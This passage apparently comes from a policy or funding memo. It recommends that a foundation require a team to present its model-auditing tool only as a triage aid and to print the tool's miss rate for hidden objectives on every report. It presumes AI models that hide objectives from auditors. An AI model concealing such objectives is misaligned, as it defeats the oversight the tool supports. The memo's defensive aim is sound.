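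The foundation's agreement should therefore require the team to describe the tool only as a way to decide which models need a closer look, until outside testers have measured how often it misses objectives on the kind of model a company wants to release. The foundation can't control what companies do with a published tool, but it can require the team to print the miss rate on every report the tool produces.
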